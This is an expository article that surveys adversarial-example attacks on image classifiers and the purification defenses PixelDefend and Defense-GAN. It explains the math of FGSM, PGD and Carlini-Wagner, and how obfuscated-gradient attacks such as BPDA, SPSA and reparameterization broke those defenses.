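# PixelDefend and Defense-GAN: Purifying Adversarial Images with Generative Models, and How the Defenses Were Broken

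## Adversarial images and the idea of purifying them

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN are two methods for protecting image classifiers, the neural networks that assign a label such as "cat" or "truck" to a picture. Both appeared at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, in 2018. They address adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Both methods leave the classifier unchanged and replace each incoming image with a nearby one that is plausible according to a generative model, a network trained on ordinary pictures. Researchers call this purification. Attackers had broken both defenses by 2019.

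### Small changes, wrong labels

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network label it wrongly, and found one that people could hardly see for every network and image they tried. Random noise is far less harmful. When they added so much noise to MNIST, a standard set of grayscale handwritten digits, that the digits were barely readable, a network still labeled 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

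The changes also carry over from one network to another, a property known as transferability. Images that Szegedy and colleagues built to fool one small network caused a 20% error rate in an even smaller one, which had made no errors on the originals. Research on adversarial images continues, with *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) as a recent example.

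"Slightly" needs a number. To a classifier an image is a list of values, 784 of them for an MNIST digit (28 by 28 pixels) and 3,072 for a picture from CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes (32 by 32 pixels, three color values each). Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list three common ways to measure the distance between two such lists:

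- The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single value.
- The $\ell_2$ distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares of all the changes.
- The $\ell_0$ distance is the number of pixels that differ.

They acknowledge that none of these matches human perception perfectly. The perturbation budget is the largest distance, in a stated norm, that the attacker may move an image. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under a given attack and budget. The choice of attack matters because, as Carlini and Wagner point out, an attack can only give an upper bound on robustness, and a weak attack gives a bound that is too high.

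Some papers measure color from 0 to 255 and others from 0 to 1. A change of 8 on the first scale is about 0.031 on the second, and this is a common $\ell_\infty$ budget for CIFAR-10. For MNIST, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) reports a "normalized" $\ell_2$ distortion, which is the ordinary $\ell_2$ norm divided by the number of pixels, 784. The paper gives the same quantity as both 1.45 and 0.0019, which is consistent with this definition. A normalized distortion of 0.005 is therefore an ordinary $\ell_2$ distance of about 3.9.

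### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* how a change of 0.031 per value can overturn a confident decision. Suppose a classifier computes a score as a weighted sum of its 3,072 inputs, and each weight is either 0.02 or −0.02. The attacker raises each input by 0.031 where the weight is positive and lowers it by 0.031 where the weight is negative. Each change then shifts the score in the same direction by 0.02 × 0.031 = 0.00062, so the total shift is 3,072 × 0.00062, or about 1.9.

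If a coin toss decides the direction for each input instead, the pushes mostly cancel, and the typical shift in the score is only $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ times a single push, or about 0.03. The worst-case change uses the same $\ell_\infty$ budget but moves the score 55 times as far. In general, the worst-case shift is $\epsilon m n$, where $\epsilon$ is the budget, $m$ is the average weight size and $n$ is the number of inputs, so it grows with the size of the image while the change to each pixel stays invisible.

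Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not weighted sums, behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that networks are less linear along the attack direction than along a random one, the opposite of what the linear account assumes. The arithmetic still shows how many small changes can add up to a large one, but it looks incomplete as an explanation of why deep networks in particular fail.

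### The attacks, and training against them

For a real network the attacker gets the direction of each push from a gradient. The loss $L(x, y)$ is a number that is large when the network does badly on image $x$ with true label $y$, and its gradient with respect to the pixels gives, for each pixel, the direction that makes the loss grow. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step that uses the whole budget at once:

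$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y)).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on the 0–1 scale, this one step made a network mislabel 89.4% of MNIST test digits.

The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each and clipping the result to stay within the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is essentially the same procedure, though it often starts from a random point within the budget. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) treats the two as one method.

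Carlini and Wagner's attack turns the problem around. It has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest change that works, by minimizing

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(x').$$

The term $\ell(x')$ is positive while any other label scores higher than the wrong label the attacker wants, and zero once the wanted label has the top score. The constant $c$, chosen by binary search, controls the trade-off between keeping the change small and making the attack succeed. The attack became known for breaking defensive distillation, a defense that had seemed to cut attackers' success rate from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner succeeded on 100% of images.

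The most direct answer to such attacks is adversarial training: make adversarial examples during training and teach the classifier their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9% this way. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form, a choice of network weights $\theta$ that minimizes the worst-case loss:

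$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big].$$

PGD approximates the inner maximum at every training step. Networks trained with FGSM instead, at a large budget, had no resistance to PGD because they had overfitted to the narrow set of images that FGSM makes. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8, PGD training gave 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. It also lowered accuracy on clean images to 87.3%, from the 95.2% that the same kind of network reaches with ordinary training.

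Such a figure also depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the classifier and any defense around it, including their weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that access and may, for example, build adversarial images on a substitute network and rely on transferability. Mądry and colleagues ran seven-step PGD against their CIFAR-10 network in both settings. Accuracy was 50.0% when they computed the attack on the network itself, 64.2% when they used a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when they used a copy with only ordinary training. High accuracy against only the last kind of attack may be weak evidence that a defense works. For this reason, Athalye and colleagues call for adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs against a particular defense after its details are fixed.

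### Back to the manifold

Adversarial training requires retraining the classifier, and it prepares the classifier for the attacks included in that training. A defender who doesn't want to retrain the classifier or anticipate specific attacks can try to repair the image before classifying it. Repairing the image requires a model of what ordinary images look like. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN use two different kinds of generative model for this purpose.

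One kind of generative model assigns a probability to any image. PixelCNN, the model PixelDefend uses, predicts each pixel value from the ones before it and multiplies the predicted probabilities together. The other kind, which includes generative adversarial networks (GANs), uses a generator network $G$ to turn a latent code, a short vector $z$ of random numbers, into an image $G(z)$. A GAN is trained with a second network, the discriminator, which estimates whether an image is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to distinguish real images from generated ones, and the generator to make them indistinguishable. A GAN doesn't give the probability of a given image, but the set of all images $G$ can produce, called its range, can stand in for the set of plausible images. A defender can then search the range for the image closest to the input.

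The case for purification rests on the guess that pictures of real things lie on or near a surface of much lower dimension than the space of all possible images, called the data manifold, and that adversarial images lie off it. Real pictures must fill only a tiny part of the space, because setting 3,072 color values at random almost certainly produces static. Szegedy and colleagues had already described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling rarely hits. Song and colleagues add that the classifier was not trained on images from off the manifold, so its errors there are not very surprising. If the guess is right, moving an adversarial image to the nearest point on the manifold should remove the perturbation without changing what the image shows.

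For purification to work, there must also be few adversarial images on the manifold, and the model must approximate the manifold well, even on inputs chosen by an attacker. In a discouraging early result, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a generative model that could also classify digits, and it mislabeled 97.5% of the adversarial images at $\epsilon = 0.25$. They left open whether some other form of generative training might do better.

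### MagNet and APE-GAN

Two defenses from 2017 purify images with a feedforward network, which turns an input into an output in a single pass. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) uses autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce their input after passing it through an internal representation. Meng and Chen trained them only on normal images, so they should copy normal images well and unusual ones badly. A detector rejects any image that differs too much from its copy, with the threshold set so that few normal images are rejected (at most 0.1% per detector on MNIST). On CIFAR-10, a second type of detector compares the classifier's outputs for the image and its copy, and rejects the image if they differ strongly. Images that pass go through another autoencoder, the "reformer", and the classifier receives only the reformer's output.

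Carlini and Wagner's $\ell_2$ attack reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 0%. MagNet raised it to 93.7%, counting rejected images as successes, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 90.6% to 86.8%. The attacker in this test knew the classifier but not MagNet's weights, a setting Meng and Chen call "black-box". When they also gave the attacker the reformer, accuracy fell to about zero.

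Meng and Chen therefore argued for a middle setting, the grey-box attack, in which the attacker knows everything about the defense except its weights. To protect against this attack, they trained eight different reformers and picked one at random for use. Accuracy stayed above 90% when the attack was built on the wrong reformer, fell almost to zero when it was built on the right one, and averaged about 81%. That average is close to what we would expect if the attacker had a one-in-eight chance of guessing the right reformer, so the defense depended on the attacker being unable to fool several reformers at once. Meng and Chen acknowledged that their good results might reflect attacks that were "not powerful enough".

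In *APE-GAN*, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2017) trained a GAN's generator to repair adversarial images. The generator takes the adversarial image as input instead of a random code, and training rewards outputs that match the clean original pixel by pixel and that the discriminator classifies as real. Although the training inputs were all FGSM images, the generator also helped against other attacks. Under Carlini and Wagner's $\ell_2$ attack, the error rate fell from 100% to 1.5% on MNIST and to 30.5% on CIFAR-10, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images.

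*MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) broke both defenses in November 2017. The attack on MagNet stayed within its grey-box setting. Carlini and Wagner trained 32 autoencoders of their own and searched for images that evaded all the local detectors and still fooled the classifier after passing through any of the local reformers. Images that beat this many copies usually beat the defender's version as well.

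Attacking APE-GAN took them even less work. They put the generator in front of the classifier, treated the two as one longer network, and ran their usual attack on it. The table gives the success rates and the average $\ell_2$ change in the successful images, for attacks aimed at a randomly chosen wrong label.

| Defense | Dataset | Attack success | $\ell_2$ change, no defense | $\ell_2$ change, with defense |
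|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | MNIST | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| MagNet | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| APE-GAN | MNIST | 100% | 2.04 | 2.17 |
| APE-GAN | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.43 | 0.72 |

The defenses forced the attacker to change the images more, but the changes were still small in absolute terms. APE-GAN's generator was meant to repair the adversarial images, but it moved them about a third farther from the originals, from an average distance of 4.3 to 5.8, and darkened faint lines that the attack had drawn. The attack had found inputs that the cleaning network itself made errors on by following the gradient, which passes through a feedforward cleaner as easily as through the classifier behind it.

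PixelDefend and Defense-GAN purify an image through a search instead of a single pass. PixelDefend rebuilds the image one color value at a time, using a model of image probability to choose each value. Defense-GAN runs many steps of gradient descent to find a latent code from which its generator produces an image that matches the input. The classifier then receives an image chosen for its plausibility, and an attacker who wants a gradient has to compute it through the whole search.

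## PixelDefend and the attack that broke it, 2017-2018

PixelDefend rests on an empirical claim by Song and colleagues: adversarial images mostly lie where the distribution of training images has low probability. They checked this with PixelCNN, which goes through an image along each row and then down to the next, so that the probability of the whole image is

$$p(X) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

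For each factor, the network spreads probability over the 256 values a color can take. The product of 3,072 such factors is tiny, so Song and colleagues use bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of $p(X)$ divided by the number of factors. A lower figure means a more likely image. A model that gave all 256 values equal probability would assign every image 8 bits per dimension, while CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.0 under PixelCNN. A rise of only 0.1 makes a CIFAR-10 image about $2^{307}$ times less likely.

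### Are adversarial images unlikely images?

To turn likelihood into a statistical test, Song and colleagues ranked a new image $X'$ among the $N$ training images $X_1, \dots, X_N$:

$$p\text{-value} = \frac{1}{N+1}\Big(1 + \text{number of } i \text{ with } p(X_i) \le p(X')\Big).$$

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so an image less likely than all of them gets a p-value of 1/50,001, and one in the middle of the ranking gets about 0.5. The p-values of clean test images were spread nearly evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if the images come from the same distribution as the training images. Changing pixel values by up to 8 (on the 0–255 scale) shifted the p-values away from this even spread, although the PixelCNN had no information about the attacks or the classifier. The test worked best on images altered by random noise, FGSM or BIM. The shift was also clear for Carlini and Wagner's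 attack and for DeepFool, which repeatedly approximates the classifier's decision boundary by a flat surface and moves the image toward it.

Song and colleagues concluded that adversarial images fool classifiers mainly because they differ from the images used in training, but their own results with random noise make this hard to accept. Only 175 of the 10,000 clean test images had more than 4.5 bits per dimension, which indicates low likelihood. Adding random noise of size 8 raised that number to 9,874 but lowered accuracy only from 92.0% to 87.3%, while FGSM perturbations of the same size lowered it to 15%. Since the classifier still labeled most of the low-likelihood noisy images correctly, low likelihood can't be the main reason adversarial images fool it.

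Song and colleagues replied that resistance to noise is a property of particular networks and doesn't follow from the data. As proof, they described a classifier that guesses at random whenever an image has 4.5 or more bits per dimension. They estimated that it would get 90.6% accuracy on clean images and 11.0% on noisy ones. This example shows that a classifier *can* do well on clean images and fail on unlikely ones, but it doesn't explain why ordinary classifiers fail on adversarial images in particular.

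A simpler problem is that none of the attacks was designed to keep the likelihood high. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) added that goal in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. They set a detection threshold of 4.68 bits per dimension, which flagged 1% of clean images and 99.7% of ordinary PGD images. Then they ran PGD on an objective that rewarded both misclassification and high likelihood under the PixelCNN. The detector caught none of the resulting images, which had higher likelihoods than the originals. So the low likelihood that Song and colleagues measured seems to be a side effect of using attacks that didn't optimize for it.

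### The purification algorithm

PixelDefend searches near the input $X$ for the most probable image:

$$\max_{X^*} \; p(X^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|X^* - X\|_\infty \le \epsilon_{\text{defend}}.$$

A large $\epsilon_{\text{defend}}$ may change what the picture shows, and a small one may leave the perturbation in place. Song and colleagues set $\epsilon_{\text{defend}}$ to 16 for CIFAR-10, twice the usual attack budget of 8.

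Solving this problem exactly would take far too much computation. Song and colleagues tried L-BFGS-B, a gradient-based optimizer that keeps each variable within bounds, from 100 random starting points on each of ten FGSM images. Most runs ended with a less probable image, which they attributed to PixelCNN's rugged gradients. Uesato and colleagues later found that gradient descent did raise the likelihood when the model described each color value with a smooth mixture of curves instead of 256 separate probabilities, so the difficulty came at least partly from how PixelDefend's PixelCNN represented its output.

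PixelDefend uses a greedy search instead. It goes through the rows, the columns and the three color channels in order. At each value it does the following:

1. It marks out the allowed range. For a value of 100 and $\epsilon_{\text{defend}} = 16$, this is 84 to 116.
2. It runs PixelCNN on the partly purified image to get a probability for each of the 256 possible values, given the values already chosen.
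3. It picks the most probable value in the allowed range and moves on.

If a pixel in the attacked image has the value 100, the algorithm must choose a value from 84 to 116, even if PixelCNN gives 130 the highest probability. If the attacker had a budget of 8, the original value lay between 92 and 108, so it is among the choices. The algorithm isn't guaranteed to find it. It never revises an earlier choice, and choosing the most probable value for each pixel in turn need not produce the most probable image overall. On the ten test images, the purified versions were more probable than the FGSM images but less probable than the clean ones. Song and colleagues reused intermediate results to raise the speed to 3.6 CIFAR-10 images per second on one GPU.

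Purification also alters clean images, so an adaptive variant leaves an image alone if it is already likely enough, which on CIFAR-10 meant below 3.2 bits per dimension. The paper mistakenly describes the rule as leaving unlikely images alone, which would defeat the purpose. Song and colleagues chose the threshold using the attacks they planned to test against, and acknowledged that this version is no longer strictly independent of the attack. It also looks vulnerable to Uesato and colleagues' likelihood-raising attack, since an adversarial image pushed below the threshold would go to the classifier unpurified.

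### What the original tests found

The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy at an attack budget of 8, with a 62-layer residual network (ResNet) as the classifier. The last column shows the lowest accuracy under any of the attacks tested.

| Defense | Clean | FGSM | BIM | Carlini–Wagner | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FGSM adversarial training | 91% | 91% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
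| BIM adversarial training | 87% | 52% | 32% | 42% | 32% |
| PixelDefend | 85% | 46% | 46% | 78% | 46% |
| FGSM adversarial training + adaptive PixelDefend | 90% | 70% | 70% | 80% | 70% |

On these figures, PixelDefend raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 0% to 46% without retraining, but lowered accuracy on clean images by seven points. Combined with FGSM adversarial training, it reached 70% under the strongest attack, more than twice the best result from adversarial training alone.

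However, these attacks targeted the classifier without its purifier. As Uesato and colleagues point out, this makes them transfer attacks, with the undefended network as the substitute. To an attacker who knows about PixelDefend, the target is the purifier and the classifier together. Song and colleagues gave three reasons for thinking that such an end-to-end attack would be hard:

- They had tried one. They wrote out the whole purification as a single differentiable network (researchers call this "unrolling") and ran BIM on it. The network was so deep that the gradients vanished, meaning that they shrank to almost nothing on the way back to the input. After about 10 hours on one GPU the attack had produced 100 images, all identical to the originals.
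- L-BFGS-B had failed to optimize the likelihood, which suggested that other gradient-based methods would also struggle.
- They had trained PixelCNN and the classifier separately, so the changes that make an image more probable should have little to do with the changes that make the classifier err. An attacker would have trouble achieving both at once.

Uesato and colleagues' combined attack weakens the third reason, at least for detection, because it achieved both at once. The other two reasons show only that particular gradient methods failed. Song and colleagues promised to release their code and invited others to attack it.

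### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye and colleagues took up that kind of invitation for a whole group of defenses. They had noticed that many new defenses resisted iterative attacks only because the attacks had no useful gradient to follow. They called this effect obfuscated gradients and described three forms of it:

- *Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong, because the defense contains a step such as rounding that has no useful derivative, or because it is numerically unstable.
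- *Stochastic gradients* vary from one run to the next, because the defense makes random choices.
- *Vanishing or exploding gradients* shrink to nothing or grow without limit, typically because the defense runs a network many times in a row.

They placed PixelDefend in the last group. They also listed five warning signs that a defense is obfuscating gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
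- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- Attacks with an unlimited budget succeed less than 100% of the time.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial images where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

Each sign is a case where an advantage that should help an attacker makes no difference or even hurts. For example, an attacker allowed to change a picture without limit could replace it entirely, so if the attack succeeds less than 100% of the time, its search got stuck.

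The original PixelDefend results already contained one of these signs. Attacks designed without considering the purifier reduced accuracy to 46%, while the attack designed with full knowledge of it changed no pixels. The better-informed attack did worse, which suggests that it was faulty. Researchers still miss such signs. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, describes a defense whose accuracy fell to 0% after a one-line change to its evaluation code, and argues that the figures in the original paper already revealed the problem.

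### BPDA, the attack that worked

Athalye and colleagues introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) to get around missing or useless gradients. An attack alternates between a forward pass, which computes the classifier's output and loss for the current image, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient. BPDA runs the real defense on the forward pass, but on the backward pass it replaces the component that causes the gradient problem with a similar function that is easy to differentiate.

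For a purifier $g$ the simplest replacement is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has derivative 1. If $f(u)$ is the classifier's loss on an image $u$, the approximation at an input $\hat{x}$ is

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u=g(\hat{x})}.$$

The attacker purifies the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the purified image, and applies the resulting step to the unpurified one.

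As a toy example, suppose that $g$ rounds a single number to the nearest 0.1 and the loss is $f(u) = u^2$. At $x = 0.43$ the rounded value is 0.4 and the loss is 0.16. The true gradient is 0, because a tiny change in $x$ still rounds to 0.4, so an ordinary gradient attack stops here. BPDA uses the derivative of $u^2$ at $u = 0.4$, which is 0.8. Because this is positive, the attacker increases $x$. A step of 0.03 gives 0.46, which rounds to 0.5, and the loss rises to 0.25. A step of only 0.01 would leave the loss unchanged, but the next gradient would again be 0.8, so the attacker would keep increasing $x$. BPDA gradients are approximate, so the attack often needs more steps than one with exact gradients.

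The identity is a reasonable stand-in only if the purifier's output stays close to its input. PixelDefend guarantees this because it can change each value by at most 16 out of 255. Song and colleagues set that limit to preserve the picture's content, but it also helps this attack.

Closeness alone doesn't guarantee that the attack will work, though. With $\epsilon_{\text{defend}} = 16$ and an attack budget of 8, a perfect purifier could undo every allowed change and return the same clean image each time. BPDA's gradients would then be no help to the attacker. Only an experiment could show whether the real PixelDefend fell far enough short of this for the attack to succeed.

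Athalye and colleagues used BPDA with a budget of 0.031 (8 on the larger scale) to reduce the accuracy of a classifier protected by PixelDefend to 9%, from 95% for the same classifier on clean images. The attack had to run the real purifier on the forward pass, but it never had to differentiate through it. Using the identity on both passes, which amounts to attacking the bare classifier, was completely ineffective. At 3.6 images per second, purifying the image for 100 attack steps would take about half a minute, compared with six minutes per image for the failed unrolled attack.

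They also tested PixelDefend in front of a classifier with PGD adversarial training. That classifier alone has 47% accuracy under their attack, and adding PixelDefend did not make it more robust. Song and colleagues had reported 70% for a different combination, FGSM training with the adaptive variant of PixelDefend, so this was not an exact retest of their best system. The result does remove the main reason to expect the two methods to strengthen each other.

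Athalye and colleagues also used a different, more accurate residual network and a pretrained PixelCNN++, an improved version of PixelCNN, whose output they converted into 256 separate probabilities. The difference between the PixelCNN models is probably minor, because Song and colleagues had also started from a PixelCNN++ implementation and changed its output in the same way.

Uesato and colleagues broke PixelDefend without using gradients, which is better evidence that the break did not depend on one implementation. Their attack, SPSA, adds a small random pattern to the image, subtracts the same pattern from the original image, and compares the loss in the two cases. The attack averages many of these comparisons to estimate which way to change the image, and the attacker needs only the outputs of the full system. On their version of PixelDefend, which purified images by gradient descent,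 accuracy was 75% on transferred FGSM images and 10% under SPSA. They warned that exact values could vary with the implementation, but two different attacks on two different versions of PixelDefend gave accuracies within one percentage point of each other.

Bai, Feng and colleagues, in *Hilbert-based Generative Defense for Adversarial Examples*, later measured 15% accuracy for PixelDefend under BPDA and tried to improve the defense. Their variant visits the pixels along a Hilbert curve, a winding path that keeps neighboring pixels close together. It had 39% accuracy under the same attack, and a vote among eight such curves had 52%. But they stopped the attack after 20 steps of size 0.5, while Athalye and colleagues use between 100 and 10,000 steps. If the step size is on the 0–255 scale that they use elsewhere, no pixel value could change by more than 10 in total. The attack also took more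 steps on average against the variants, 14 to 17 instead of 11, so a longer attack might well have removed much of their advantage over PixelDefend.

### Nine defenses at one conference

PixelDefend was one of nine defenses that Athalye and colleagues examined. They reported that ICLR 2018 had accepted 13 defense papers, and that these nine claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. The table shows the accuracy that remained under the team's attacks. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

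| Defense | Obfuscated gradients | Dataset | Budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 5% |
| Input transformations | Shattered | ImageNet | 0.005 (normalized $\ell_2$) | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 0% |
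| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | MNIST | 0.005 (normalized $\ell_2$) | 55% |
| PGD adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 ($\ell_\infty$) | 15% |

Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues report breaking six of those completely and Defense-GAN partly. They could not reduce the claimed robustness of the other two, which were forms of adversarial training. For randomized defenses, they used expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over many random draws.

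Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros, shows that a combined defense can look much stronger than it is. With adversarial training, it seemed to give 80% accuracy. BPDA cut this to 30%, well below the accuracy of adversarial training alone, probably because the training used a weak attack and the network learned to resist only that attack.

Yang Song, PixelDefend's first author, and colleagues don't seem to have published a rebuttal. Athalye and colleagues showed their results to the researchers whose defenses they had attacked, and they thank Song for useful discussion. The ICLR poster by Song and colleagues repeats the improvement from 32% to 70% and does not mention the attack. The nearest thing to a response is another paper, by three of PixelDefend's five authors and a new colleague. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative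 Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) calls adversarial training and certified defenses the strongest to date, but does not make that claim for PixelDefend.

In that paper they used a GAN to attack classifiers, searching its latent codes for images that a classifier would mislabel. The images did not have to stay close to an original photograph, so they paid online workers to confirm what each one showed. The attack succeeded more than 84% of the time on each of three datasets, even against classifiers with strong defenses. These images came directly from a model of ordinary pictures, and purification was supposed to make images safe by moving them toward what such a model produces.

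## Defense-GAN, partly broken in 2018 and fully in 2019

Defense-GAN also replaces each input with a plausible image, but it sets no limit on how far the replacement may be from the input. In *Defense-GAN* (2018), Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa train a generator on clean images and project each input onto the generator's range before classifying it. They expected this to remove most of an adversarial perturbation, because the generator was not trained to reproduce perturbations.

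### How the projection works

The generator comes from a Wasserstein GAN (WGAN), a variant of the GAN that is more stable to train. Its discriminator $D$ gives each image a score instead of a probability of being real, and the two networks compete over the difference between the average scores of real and generated images:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z}[D(G(z))].$$

If the generator has enough capacity and is trained successfully, the average distance from a real image to the nearest generated one should shrink toward zero. The defense would then leave clean images almost unchanged.

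To classify an image $x$, Defense-GAN looks for the latent code whose image is closest to it:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|_2^2.$$

This problem has many local minima, so the defense approximates the answer:

1. It draws $R$ random starting codes.
2. From each one it takes $L$ steps of gradient descent on the squared distance between $G(z)$ and $x$.
3. It keeps the code that gives the smallest distance and passes $G(z)$ to the classifier.

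The defender computes the gradient in step 2. It depends only on how well the generated image matches the input, not on the classifier.

Samangouei and colleagues tested different values of $L$ and $R$ on MNIST under black-box FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.3$. Their attacker trained a substitute network on 150 images, plus synthetic ones labeled by querying the target. The table gives accuracy with $R = 10$.

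| Gradient steps $L$ | Clean images | Black-box FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 93% | 80% |
| 100 | 97% | 90% |
| 400 | 99% | 93% |
| 1,600 | 99.6% | 91% |

More steps always improved accuracy on clean images, but under attack, accuracy peaked and then fell. Samangouei and colleagues attribute the fall to long searches, which start to reconstruct the perturbation along with the digit. If so, the generator can reproduce at least part of the perturbation, and stopping early helps protect the classifier. They acknowledged that $L$ and $R$ may be hard to tune without knowing the attack.

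The number of restarts mattered even more. With $L = 100$, increasing the number of starts from one to 20 raised accuracy on clean images from 70% to over 99%, and accuracy under attack from 53% to 95%. Restarts can run in parallel, but running time grows in proportion to $L$. At $L = 50$ and $R = 10$, the search took 0.17 seconds per image on one GPU.

Samangouei and colleagues also proposed using the final distance between $G(z^*)$ and $x$ to detect attacks, since a clean image should lie closer to the generator's range than an adversarial one. Detection worked well against FGSM when $L$ and $R$ were large, but less well when the perturbation was very small.

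### The white-box claims

The most striking results were for white-box attacks. Classifier A, one of the four tested, had 99.7% accuracy on clean MNIST digits. Without a defense, FGSM reduced this to 21.7% and Carlini and Wagner's attack reduced it to 14.1%. With Defense-GAN, at $L = 200$ and $R = 10$, accuracy under the two attacks was 98.8% and 98.9%, respectively. With MagNet, the autoencoder defense, it was 19.1% and 3.8%.

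Samangouei and colleagues attributed this to the search loop. The generator and the classifier form one feedforward network, which is easy to differentiate, but the code $z_L$ at the end of the search depends on the input $x$ through every step:

$$z_1 = z_0 - \eta \nabla_z \|G(z_0) - x\|_2^2, \qquad z_2 = z_1 - \eta \nabla_z \|G(z_1) - x\|_2^2, \qquad \dots$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. To compute the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to $x$, an attacker has to unroll all $L$ steps and apply the chain rule through each. Samangouei and colleagues argued that this becomes prohibitive as $L$ grows. As evidence, they noted that classifier A's accuracy under white-box FGSM rose from 94.7% at $L = 25$ to 98.8% at $L = 200$. But a longer search also reconstructs clean images better. Another of their classifiers gained about six percentage points of accuracy on clean images over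 the same range of $L$, so better reconstruction could explain most of the difference.

The paper's own results already showed two of the warning signs of obfuscated gradients. One is that black-box attacks lowered accuracy more than white-box attacks did. These are the accuracies for classifier A under FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.3$, with the same $L$ and $R$ in every test. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small grayscale pictures of clothing.

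| Dataset | Black-box FGSM | White-box FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.1% | 98.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 58.6% | 87.9% |

On Fashion-MNIST, the better-informed attack left accuracy 29 points higher.

The other sign is that Carlini and Wagner's attack often failed, even though it has no limit on how much it can change an image. Athalye and colleagues pointed out that it made the most vulnerable defended model err on only 30% of images and the strongest on under 5%, and they concluded that unrolling the search had broken the gradients. The attack also ran for only 100 iterations and used a single fixed value of $c$ instead of a binary search.

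### Adversarial images inside the generator's range

Athalye and colleagues avoided the search loop by changing what the attacker optimizes. A perfect projector leaves any image that is already in the generator's range exactly where it is. The attacker can therefore search for an adversarial image among the generator's own outputs, by minimizing

$$\|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z)).$$

This is Carlini and Wagner's attack, except that it optimizes the latent code $z$ instead of the pixels. The gradient passes through the generator only once, so it neither vanishes nor explodes. Athalye and colleagues call this approach reparameterization.

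They started from the code whose image was closest to $x$ and ran 50,000 steps, which took under a minute per image. The search succeeded every time. The mean normalized distortion was 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for the same attack on the undefended classifier, so even a perfect Defense-GAN would have made the attacker change the images only about 1.5 times as much. If the projection were perfect, the proposed detector would also miss these images, because their distance from the generator's range is zero.

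The real Defense-GAN resisted this attack. Its search ends near the adversarial image but not exactly on it, and the classifier usually labels the nearby image correctly. This is probably because an attack that minimizes distortion stops just past the decision boundary, where a small shift is enough to undo it. The imprecise search therefore protected the classifier from images that an exact projection would have let through.

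Athalye and colleagues attacked the defense as implemented using BPDA, again replacing the purification step with the identity function on the backward pass. The attack reduced accuracy to 55%, and the successful adversarial examples had a maximum normalized distortion of 0.0051. The paper gives the success rate as 45% in its main text and 50% in its appendix, and the 55% accuracy matches the 45% figure.

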